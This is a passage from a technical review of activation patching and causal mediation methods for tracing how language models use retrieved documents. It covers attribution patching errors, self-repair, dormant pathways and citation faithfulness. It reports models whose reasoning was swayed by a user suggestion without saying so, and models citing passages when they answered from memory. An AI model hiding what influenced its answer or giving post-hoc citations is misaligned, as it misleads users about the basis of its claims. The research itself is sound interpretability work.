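Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching large sites first, such as the residual stream, and then single heads, MLP layers or neurons. In TAS-B, patching the output of a whole attention layer had no notable effect, but patching individual heads identified four that together restored slightly more than the entire difference in score. Patching a large component can therefore show no notable effect even when some of its parts matter.

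### Restoring and disrupting

The procedure above copies clean activations into the corrupted run. This restores the original behaviour if the patched site is sufficient for it. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run disrupts the behaviour if the site is necessary. (Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising.)

They explain the difference with logic gates, which also fit retrieval. Suppose the corrupted prompt contains an irrelevant document, and the model needs one head to recognise that the original document is about Uganda and another to copy the city. This is an AND gate. Restoring either head alone does nothing, because the other is still processing the irrelevant document, but disrupting either head breaks the answer. If instead both heads copy the city and either is enough, they form an OR gate. Restoring one brings back the answer, while disrupting one has no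 effect. A sweep in only one direction would therefore miss one of these pairs.

Restoring a component also restores the effects of earlier components that its saved value reflects. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron restores the answer, because its saved value already reflects the head's work, but restoring only the head does not. Disruption identifies both components. In a RAG system, a late site with a score near 1 may therefore be only where the answer appears, and we need to examine earlier sites to learn how the model produced it.

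If both documents name a city, either prompt can be labeled "clean". Copying an activation from the Jinja run into the Kampala run disrupts the answer "Kampala" and also tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce "Jinja".

### Total and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied an established theory of indirect effects to language models. In its introductory example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease being treated. The drug therefore has an indirect effect through aspirin and a direct effect by other routes. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug and an internal component to the aspirin.

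Let X be 1 for the Kampala document and 0 for the Jinja document, let A be the activation of the component, and let Y be the logit difference. The total effect is Y(X ← 1) − Y(X ← 0), as before, and the new quantity is

natural indirect effect = Y(X ← 0, A(X ← 1)) − Y(X ← 0)

The indirect effect is the change in output when A behaves as if the document named Kampala while the prompt still contains Jinja. Each term corresponds to one run of the model:

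| Run | Document in the prompt | Activation A | Term | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Kampala | its own | Y(X ← 1) | 4 |
| Corrupted | Jinja | its own | Y(X ← 0) | −2 |
| Restoring | Jinja | copied from the clean run | Y(X ← 0, A(X ← 1)) | 2.5 |
| Disrupting | Kampala | copied from the corrupted run | Y(X ← 1, A(X ← 0)) | 1 |

The normalised score of 0.75 is the indirect effect (4.5) divided by the total effect (6). The disrupting run gives the natural direct effect, which is the change in output when the document changes but A does not: 1 − (−2) = 3. The direct and indirect effects add up to 7.5, more than the total effect of 6, which can happen when components interact.

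The restoring run has no equivalent in a drug trial, because a patient who did not take the drug would have to take exactly as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

### Copying and relevance in ATLAS

Farahani and Johansson used this framework in 2024 to trace how the retrieval model ATLAS uses a document. They worked with about 1,250 questions covering 27 relations, such as capitals, birthplaces and owners. Each question came with a one-sentence context built from a template, for example "The capital of Sweden is Stockholm". ATLAS has an encoder that reads the question and context, and a separate decoder that writes the answer. They patched the output of whole layers and, separately, the MLP and attention outputs. Each MLP or attention patch covered six adjacent layers.

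In their first experiment, Farahani and Johansson replaced the true answer in the context with a false one, such as Milan. They measured indirect effects by running ATLAS on the true context while replacing the activations in one part of the model with those from the false context. Almost all of the indirect effect came from the positions of the swapped entity, and patching at the words for the subject (Sweden) or the relation (capital) had almost no effect. MLP layers in the middle of the network mattered more than attention. When they repeated the patches with the MLP outputs held at their unpatched values, the influence of the swapped entity fell substantially.

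They also divided the questions by whether ATLAS followed the false context or kept to the true answer. The total effects of the two groups differed by 0.985 standard deviations (Cohen's d), conventionally a large difference. Much of this difference follows from the grouping, because they sorted questions by whether the answer changed and then compared how far its log-odds moved.

The second experiment blurred the subject or the relation in the false context to test why ATLAS relies on the context. Restoring the subject shifted ATLAS towards the false answer about as much as restoring the relation did. The difference was statistically significant but tiny (d = −0.069). The indirect effect came mainly from the subject and relation words in the early layers, and increasingly from the answer entity in the later layers.

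Farahani and Johansson conclude that ATLAS has two mechanisms, one that judges whether the context is relevant and another that copies the answer from it. The best evidence for this is the change across layers in the second experiment. Subject words had almost no effect in the first experiment, but both of its contexts contained the same subject. The result therefore shows that information about the swapped entity did not pass through those positions, but not that ATLAS ignored them. The exact layers are also uncertain, since Zhang and Nanda found that patching several adjacent MLP layers together gives sharper peaks than adding up the effects of single layers.

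A check with documents that ATLAS itself had retrieved gave similar results, but it used only documents that mentioned the subject and the answer once each. ATLAS was also trained jointly with its retriever, and Farahani and Johansson acknowledge that an ordinary language model with documents in its prompt may behave differently.

### Three methods on Llama-2 and Phi-2

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, studied two such models, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters and Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. They used 1,209 unfinished factual sentences, such as "Eavan Boland was born in". For each sentence, GPT-4 wrote five short passages, only one of which contained the answer (Dublin). They wanted to compare how the models complete each sentence with and without these passages.

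In their causal tracing, they added noise, then restored the clean MLP outputs one site at a time. They focused on the last token of the subject in the question ("Boland"), where earlier work had found that much of the recall of facts from memory takes place. If restoring this site helps less when the passages are present, the model may be relying less on memory.

A second method, attention contributions, measures the length of the vector that attention moves from one token to another. It accounts for the value vectors as well as the attention weights, but it is still correlational. The third method, attention knockout, intervenes by setting the match score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so the later position gives the earlier one no weight. Wadhwa and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject or the answer in the passages.

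| Measurement | Llama-2, no passages | Llama-2, passages | Phi-2, no passages | Phi-2, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention contribution of the subject | 9.0 | 5.6 | 72.6 | 10.7 |
| Attention contribution of the answer in the passages | – | 7.1 | – | 20.9 |
| Fall in the answer's probability after blocking the subject | 95% | under 5% | about 60% | under 5% |
| Fall in the answer's probability after blocking the answer in the passages | – | 20% | – | 25% |

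In causal tracing on 50 sentences, the average indirect effect at the last subject token in Llama-2 fell from 0.2 without the passages to 0.0375 with them. A short follow-up, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), reports larger falls, by a factor of about 10 for Llama-2 and 35 for Phi-2. It also gives the 20% and 25% as the result of blocking the subject without passages, whereas the first paper gives 95% and about 60% for that case. At least one of the two papers must be wrong about this.

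All three methods indicate that the subject in the question matters much less once the passages are present. The contributions and knockouts also indicate that the last position draws more on the answer in the passages than on the subject. This fits the ATLAS result, where the answer's tokens accounted for most of the context's influence.

Both papers also make the stronger claim that the models use their memory only minimally, which is harder to accept. The causal tracing added noise only to the subject when the prompt had no passages, but to the subject and all the passages when it did. With passages, restoring the subject's MLP outputs therefore repairs a much smaller part of the damage, so the effect of restoring them could fall even if the model used its memory as much as before. The prompt also told the models to complete the sentence from "the context information and not prior knowledge",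 so they were partly following instructions when they preferred the passages.

The knockouts are more convincing because they block the same connection in both conditions, but they still leave other routes open. Blocking the answer in the passages reduced its probability by only 20% to 25%, perhaps because earlier layers had already copied the answer to other positions.

### Patching reasoning models in 2026

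These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used short answers and older models. Wadhwa and colleagues left models trained to follow instructions for future work. In October 2026, Im, Oldfield and colleagues, in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, patched two newer models that write out their reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models had to judge whether the person telling an anecdote was in the wrong. One version of the prompt added a user's suggestion, rather than a document, saying that the person was.

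The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. Among 500 responses searched from each model, at least 4 from Gemma and at least 113 from DeepSeek openly mentioned it. Most of its influence therefore did not show in the text, and a document's influence can be hidden in the same way.

Im and colleagues held each response fixed and compared the probabilities for every next token with and without the suggestion. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. They matched patching sites by position in the response because the two prompts had different lengths. To choose the sites, they first trained a small network to edit the residual stream so that one prompt produced the other's probabilities, then looked at which edits mattered most. The most important edits were often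 at the closing question and at filler tokens such as line breaks and indentation.

They then copied the model's own activations between the two prompts at these tokens. Patching the filler tokens closed 11.4% of the gap for Gemma, and patching the question closed 11.3% for DeepSeek. Patching both groups closed 16.2% for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. These patches closed 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the gap as patching the same number of random tokens. These tokens carry some of the suggestion's influence, but more than 80% of the gap remained. A retrieved document's influence may be easier to trace when the answer is a single copied name, but in a long answer it could be just as spread out.

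### Attribution patching

Patching needs a separate run for every site. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 200-token prompt takes 204,800 runs. Models have far more neurons than heads. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron sites for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Its formula for copying an activation into the clean run is

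estimated effect = (activation in corrupted run − activation in clean run) · gradient of the outcome in the clean run

This is the earlier input-times-gradient formula, applied to internal activations instead of word embeddings, and saturation distorts it in the same way.

The error can be large for attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between the city in the document and everything else, and its weight on the city is sigmoid(s), where s is 6 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run (invented figures). The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5. The gradient at s = 6 is 0.0025, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.015, about 34 times too small. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps, which adds less compute than two forward passes.

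They also describe a failure caused by cancellation. If a component raises the outcome by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, its true effect is 0.2. Overestimating the reduction by 10% gives an estimate of 0.02, so the component appears not to matter. To fix this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time ignoring the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

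Later work suggests that such repairs address only part of the problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that the error is almost uncorrelated with the curvature at the patched component. Their correction adds the second-order Taylor term, computed through the whole network. They also tried dividing the change into five smaller steps and correcting each.

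They measured errors on the five heads or neurons with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table gives some results for two tasks, completing sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and completing a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
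| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Of the two tasks, factual completion is closer to answering a question from a document, but its errors are large and the correction barely helps. The corrupted prompts in that task contained a random token, which may have made the changes in activation unusually large. Swapping one plausible city for another might give smaller errors, but someone would need to test this.

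Errors of this size can hide an important component. On the names task in GPT-2, attribution patching ranked one head 27th, though its true effect ranked 7th. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, a 2023 paper on connections between components, found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that estimates and true effects for the model π0.5 had a correlation of 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero.

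The latest remedy, from Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, relies on the observation that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the unpatched components. They use the remaining computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same total computing time only on the largest estimates.

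The gain is greater for averages over many prompts, because the same components tend to have similar errors from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned from a few prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion. This could help an engineer who wants to know which heads usually carry information from documents, but it is less useful to a reader who doubts one citation.

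Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the components with attribution patching and then patching the top ones exactly. This removes false positives but can miss a component whose effect was wrongly estimated as near zero. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical bound on how large an effect the ranking could have missed.

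## When does activation patching mislead?

Activation patching measures how the output changes when one activation takes its value from another run. The measurement is exact for the two prompts used, but it can be a poor estimate of how much a component contributes to carrying a document's influence in an unpatched run, which is what researchers usually want to know.

### Components that depend on each other

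The AND gate described earlier has the output Y = M1 × M2, where M1 and M2 are the activations of two components that are both required. Both activations are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Run | M1 | M2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with M1 restored | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with M1 disrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When an effect requires two components together, restoring only one recovers none of it, and disrupting only one removes all of it. An experimenter who only disrupts components would credit each with 100% of the effect, for a total of 200%.

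Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the results of restoring and disrupting always differ by one quantity, the interaction:

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(restoring) − Y(disrupting) + Y(corrupted)

effect of disrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

Here the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In the earlier Kampala example, restoring the component gained 4.5 but disrupting it lost only 3, so the interaction is −1.5. (The names are confusing. Pearl's natural indirect effect, defined earlier, is the effect of restoring. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a different convention, which calls that the pure indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for disrupting.)

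Interactions are hard to avoid in transformers because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers combine that information with the component's output non-linearly. If the later layers were linear, the interaction would be zero. It is large when changing the prompt greatly changes both the component's output and the information that bypasses it, and when the later computation is strongly non-linear.

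Similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small. They ranked all the attention heads by restoring and by disrupting, then compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. In the names task from the previous section, the sentence repeats one of two names and the model must supply the other. The correlation on this task was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when the corrupted prompt had no repeated name. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with no repeated name was only 0.15.

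This favours changing "Kampala" to "Jinja" over replacing the whole document. But a small change hides any component that does the same thing in both runs, such as a head that checks whether the document is relevant. Swapping the names had a similar effect. It pushed all four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, out of the top 26, although one of them had ranked second with the less similar prompts.

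The names task is a useful test because Wang and colleagues mapped a circuit of 26 heads for it in 2023, partly by removing heads in groups. The table compares their labels with the two rankings of all 144 heads in the model from the less similar prompts.

| Heads | Rank by restoring | Rank by disrupting |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest head that copies the right name to the output | 1 | 12 |
| Four backups that behave like it | 4 to 12 | 15 to 128 |
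| Nine heads that help detect the repeated name | 19 to 139 | 2 to 26 |

Restoring the strongest copying head raised the logit difference by 2.575, but disrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294. For the heads that detect the repetition, disrupting had a larger effect than restoring, because restoring them does little unless the heads that use their output are also working normally.

Testing in both directions would have found all these heads, using one more run per component, but it can still miss components that matter. Suppose Y is the larger of M1 × M2 and M3 × M4, again with every component at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring any one component leaves Y at 0 because its partner is still at 0. Disrupting any one leaves Y at 1 because the other pair still gives 1. All four components score zero in both directions, although together they determine the output.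 A model might work like this if it had two routes for copying a city from a document, each needing one head to find the city and another to move it.

Patching pairs of heads would reveal both routes, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. So researchers have to choose which groups to patch using some idea of what the heads do, as Wang and colleagues did. Vaidvanathan and colleagues concede that only an exhaustive search is guaranteed to account for every interaction.

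The contribution of a group of heads can also depend on whether other heads are disrupted. Disrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but disrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but subtract 1.08 when it is disrupted, pushing the model towards the wrong name.

### Later layers that compensate

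The backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer could cause another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

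The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the logit of the correct token, excluding its effects through later layers. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In experiments that replaced attention heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text, self-repair appeared in many later layers, across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, and sometimes the model overcorrected and did better without the head. The amount of repair also varied a lot from token to token, so no fixed correction can recover a head's contribution from the effect of removing it.

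Some of the repair comes from normalization rather than from backup components. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step. Setting a head's output to zero can even raise the correct logit when the head was supporting it, which is a reason to replace activations with plausible ones instead of zeros.

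Self-repair also affects the heads that matter most for retrieved text. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the prompt, from GPT-2 XL. The output was 0.97 logits higher than the loss of the heads' own contributions would predict. Changes in the contributions of other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51 of this.

A backup may have almost no effect until the main component is gone, so removing components one at a time misses it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes the main group first and measures how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining head. On the names task, removing the three main copying heads lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. The method ranked the eight documented backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for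 the best method that examined only the intact model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance.

The method requires the experimenter to already know which heads form the main group. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40. The score also overstates how reliable the labels are. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight "backups" had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were disrupted. The effect of another rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they were disrupted, as it should for a real backup.

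Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components are always working against the main one, and that removing the main one just releases them. Removal can't settle this because it compares only two states. They instead varied the signal in the main component gradually, from λ = 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer), and fitted a line to each later component's contribution:

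contribution = own + γ · λ

Suppose, for illustration, that own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5. The component lowers the correct answer's score by 0.3 in the normal run and raises it by 0.2 when the signal is gone. Someone who saw only these two runs would think a backup had switched on, but the component followed the same rule in both.

In the experiment, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three signal levels also predicted the contributions at levels in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch in these components. They are weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for true and false,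 and because the response flattens once the signal goes past −1.

Suppose an attention head copies "Kampala" from the document, but disrupting it barely changes the answer because other parts of the model compensate. The small effect correctly predicts what the model would do without that head, but it understates the head's role in supplying the answer in the original run. Two passages stating the same fact cause a similar problem, but here the redundancy is inside the model. This redundancy doesn't undermine tests that change the document itself, because those tests are meant to measure the effect of everything the model does in response to the new document.

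### Activations the model would not produce

Patching can also put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple geometric case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and its natural values fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. Their general proof shows that enough patches of this kind will produce an unnatural value unless the natural values fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

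In tests on real models, three methods produced activations that lay further from the natural ones than natural ones lie from each other. One method adds the average difference between two classes of activation. Another rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary of features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which direction in an activation to swap between runs.

Copying the entire residual stream at one position is safer in this respect because the copied vector occurred in a real run, but its combination with activations from another run may still be unnatural. For example, if the stream at the end of the prompt comes from the Jinja run while the document's positions still hold activations from the Kampala run, later heads will read from both.

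An unnatural activation is harmless if the unnatural part of it doesn't affect the later layers. In the simplest case, the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the rest of the computation doesn't change. Grant and colleagues contrast this with "pernicious" divergence, where the patch activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

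Their example is a small network with three hidden units, which answers A if the units' sum is positive and B if it is zero. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. When an experimenter adds the average difference between A and B activations to one of the B inputs, only the third unit turns on, and the network answers A. The experimenter sees the expected result and wrongly concludes that the difference vector works as it does in natural runs.

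Whether this matters depends on the claim. The patch shows that the added vector can control the answer, but not how the network normally reaches it.

Grant and colleagues train DAS with a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same content. On a model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence between the two without reducing accuracy. They warn that even a small divergence may open a hidden route.

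### Dormant pathways

A dormant pathway is a route that only the patch activates. Makelov and colleagues (2023) constructed such a case, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often it happens in practice. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows which mechanism a real model uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) address this by planting dormant pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit responds only above a threshold that none of the test prompts reaches, so the model answers those prompts as before. If a patch produces the expected answer with the pathways on but not with them off, it has succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

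Liu and Chen made about 1.4 million interventions and tested several ways of detecting these false successes. The most obvious measures how far the patched activation lies from the nearest natural one. Another, proposed by Grant and colleagues, adds the unnatural part of the activation to ordinary prompts and checks whether the output changes. Liu and Chen's own test forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves the whole pattern of neuron values closer to natural patterns.

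The table gives AUCs for separating false successes from genuine ones when the models had to choose between "he" and "she".

| Model and planted pathway | Distance from natural activations | Unnatural part added to ordinary prompts | Later neurons forced into range | Whole pattern adjusted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, one neuron leaves its range | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Pythia-6.9B, all neurons stay in range | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
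| Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron leaves its range | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all neurons stay in range | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Distance does worse than chance at identifying false successes, which tended to look more natural than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger change. Forcing neurons into their usual range works well if the pathway drives a neuron outside that range. It largely fails if the pathway spreads its effect over 128 neurons and only their combination is unusual. In that case, no detector was reliable on Qwen2.5-7B.

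Methods that search for a direction to patch are especially vulnerable, because the dormant pathway may be easier to use than the model's own mechanism. When the planted pathways drove neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task came through them. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share to under 5%. But when DAS could not use the directions that carry the real signal, 92% to 100% of its remaining successes on that task were false, even with the penalty.

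Liu and Chen also applied their range test to the unmodified models. Among successful patches that copied the whole activation, none depended on neurons outside their natural range, in any model or task. The highest rate of such dependence for any standard method was 0.8%. The exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B when they barred it from the main natural directions; about 30% of its successes at choosing between "is" and "are" looked suspicious.

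This supports the view that dormant pathways are rare with ordinary patching, but only for the kind the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same test detected 80% to 94% of false successes that drove neurons out of range and at most 2.6% of the others. It also examined only MLP neurons at the final position. A document's influence must pass through attention, often via other positions, so the result is weaker evidence about retrieved documents than about these short grammatical tasks.

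### Assumptions that papers leave out

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers on the internal workings of models should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists do. They list three for activation patching:

- **Circuit completeness:** the patched components account for all the causal routes.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** the patch does not activate dormant parallel routes.
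- **Metric sufficiency:** the output measure captures the behaviour of interest.

Self-repair and interactions can violate the first of these assumptions. The last can fail if researchers measure a logit difference between Kampala and Jinja but want to know whether the model used the document for a whole paragraph. How much an assumption matters depends on the claim. Researchers can say that one head carries some of a document's influence without having found every route, but they need to have found every route to conclude that the model ignored the document because that head had no effect.

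Lin and Liu checked ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method. One person coded them. None had a section on assumptions, although six discussed some of their assumptions. None included a test that could have refuted its assumptions, though three included a partial check. Five treated a good score on some measure of fit as support for a causal claim without explaining why, and three more did so in part.

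In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections. This is weak evidence because they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether such a section exists. The coders also agreed poorly on how much each paper disclosed (Cohen's κ was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 to 26 papers used a measure of fit in place of an argument. Under the stricter rule, only two of the seven papers on activation patching did so, the lowest share of any method.

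They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if that assumption failed. For a claim about a document, an author could restore and disrupt the same attention heads and report both results, which would be more informative than general caveats.

### From one prompt to many

Patching results are often averages over many prompts, which reintroduces sampling error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact effects for connections between components in GPT-2 small. A connection's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With a fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

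They then resampled the same set of prompts 100 times for each task and model, and used approximations of this kind to find a circuit from each sample. The average overlap between two circuits, meaning the share of connections in either circuit that appeared in both, was 56%. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 80%. The choice of settings sometimes mattered more than the data. For one Llama model, changing how the method averaged scores and replaced activations produced a circuit that had only 9% overlap with a typical one.

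Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting this overlap, with 80% as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their figures for whole circuits come from approximations and three simple tasks, so exact patching might do better. High overlap would not prove a circuit right, because a method that always misses backup heads can miss the same ones every time.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for the averages themselves. The experimenter first states which prompts and patches the average covers. The interval then stays valid however often the experimenter checks the results and whenever they stop, whereas an ordinary interval loses its guarantee if they keep adding prompts until the result looks good.

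The simplest confidence interval assumes only that each score lies between 0 and 1. If the number of prompts is fixed in advance, an interval of ±0.05 at 95% confidence needs log(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 740, prompts. Intervals that adapt to the observed variation can need far fewer. On the names task, restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the clean behaviour on average. The adaptive method needed 102 prompts to establish that the true average was at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the simplest interval that allows repeated checking.

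The method counts negative scores as 0 to keep all scores between 0 and 1, so a head that pushes the model towards the wrong answer gets the same score as one that does nothing. The guarantee also applies only to the stated patches. In a test on a digit classifier, a simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped between images, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee states that the method addresses how to estimate an effect, not whether it is the effect one wanted.

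To check a single citation, a reader only needs to patch the prompt that produced it, because exact patching on one prompt has no sampling error. An average over many prompts can't replace this check, because effects vary between prompts and a head that carries documents' influence on average may not have done so for this answer.

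## Do cited documents turn out to be the ones the model used?

Answers usually depend on the retrieved passages, but a citation is poor evidence that a particular answer depended on them. In the most direct test so far, six models followed an altered fact in the passages 84% to 99% of the time and otherwise answered from memory. The four largest models cited the passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they followed the altered fact.

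### Replacing a fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues ran this test using the value replacement described earlier. They asked the model each question with five retrieved passages and picked a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages but not in the question. They replaced that number with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked again. They discarded answers that gave neither the false number nor the original.

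When given passages edited to date the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. For a question about who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the edited passages dated the film to 1952, but the same model gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three passages for its answer.

The main experiment used 800 questions from ASQA, a benchmark of factual questions that take a few sentences to answer. The procedure gave a definite result for 417 to 498 of each model's answers.

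| Model | Answers from memory | 95% interval | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 12 of 27 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 36 of 38 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 35 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 50 of 56 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 66 of 70 | 98% |

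Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, presumably because they remember more. Size is not the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory nearly twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B.

These rates depend on several choices in the experiment. The table uses false dates 18 to 40 years from the true one. Closer dates lower the rate, as the earlier figures for Qwen2.5-7B showed. For Qwen2.5-14B, it falls to 8.5% when the dates are 2 to 5 years off. Adding worked examples to the prompt can raise the rate: Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 5.4% of cases with no examples and 12.6% with four. Retrieving ten passages instead of one made no significant difference.

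The treatment of objections matters most for Qwen2.5-14B. In 140 cases, the model gave the false value but questioned the source. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as answers from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

Human annotators helped find the procedure's largest error. In a first round, they disagreed with the automatic labels on 18 of 97 answers, and 15 of these disagreements came from the unedited titles mentioned earlier. Correcting this error lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

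In a second round, three annotators judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the labels. Each agreed with the labels on 77% to 82% of the answers, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (75% to 81%). Their majority vote matched the labels on 83%. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the majority attributed the answer to memory while the procedure labeled it as coming from the passages, usually because the answer had repeated the false value while objecting to it.

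The test also covers only answers that contain a suitable number, which was about 70% of answers on ASQA but 17% and 22% on two other benchmarks. And because it changes every copy of the value at once, it can show whether the model answered from the passages or from memory, but not which passage it used. A model that read a date in passage 2 and cited passage 4 would still count as having answered from the passages.

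### Citations added after the fact

In the edited runs, a post-rationalised citation is visibly wrong because the cited passage gives a different date from the answer. With the original passages, the same citation would look faithful.

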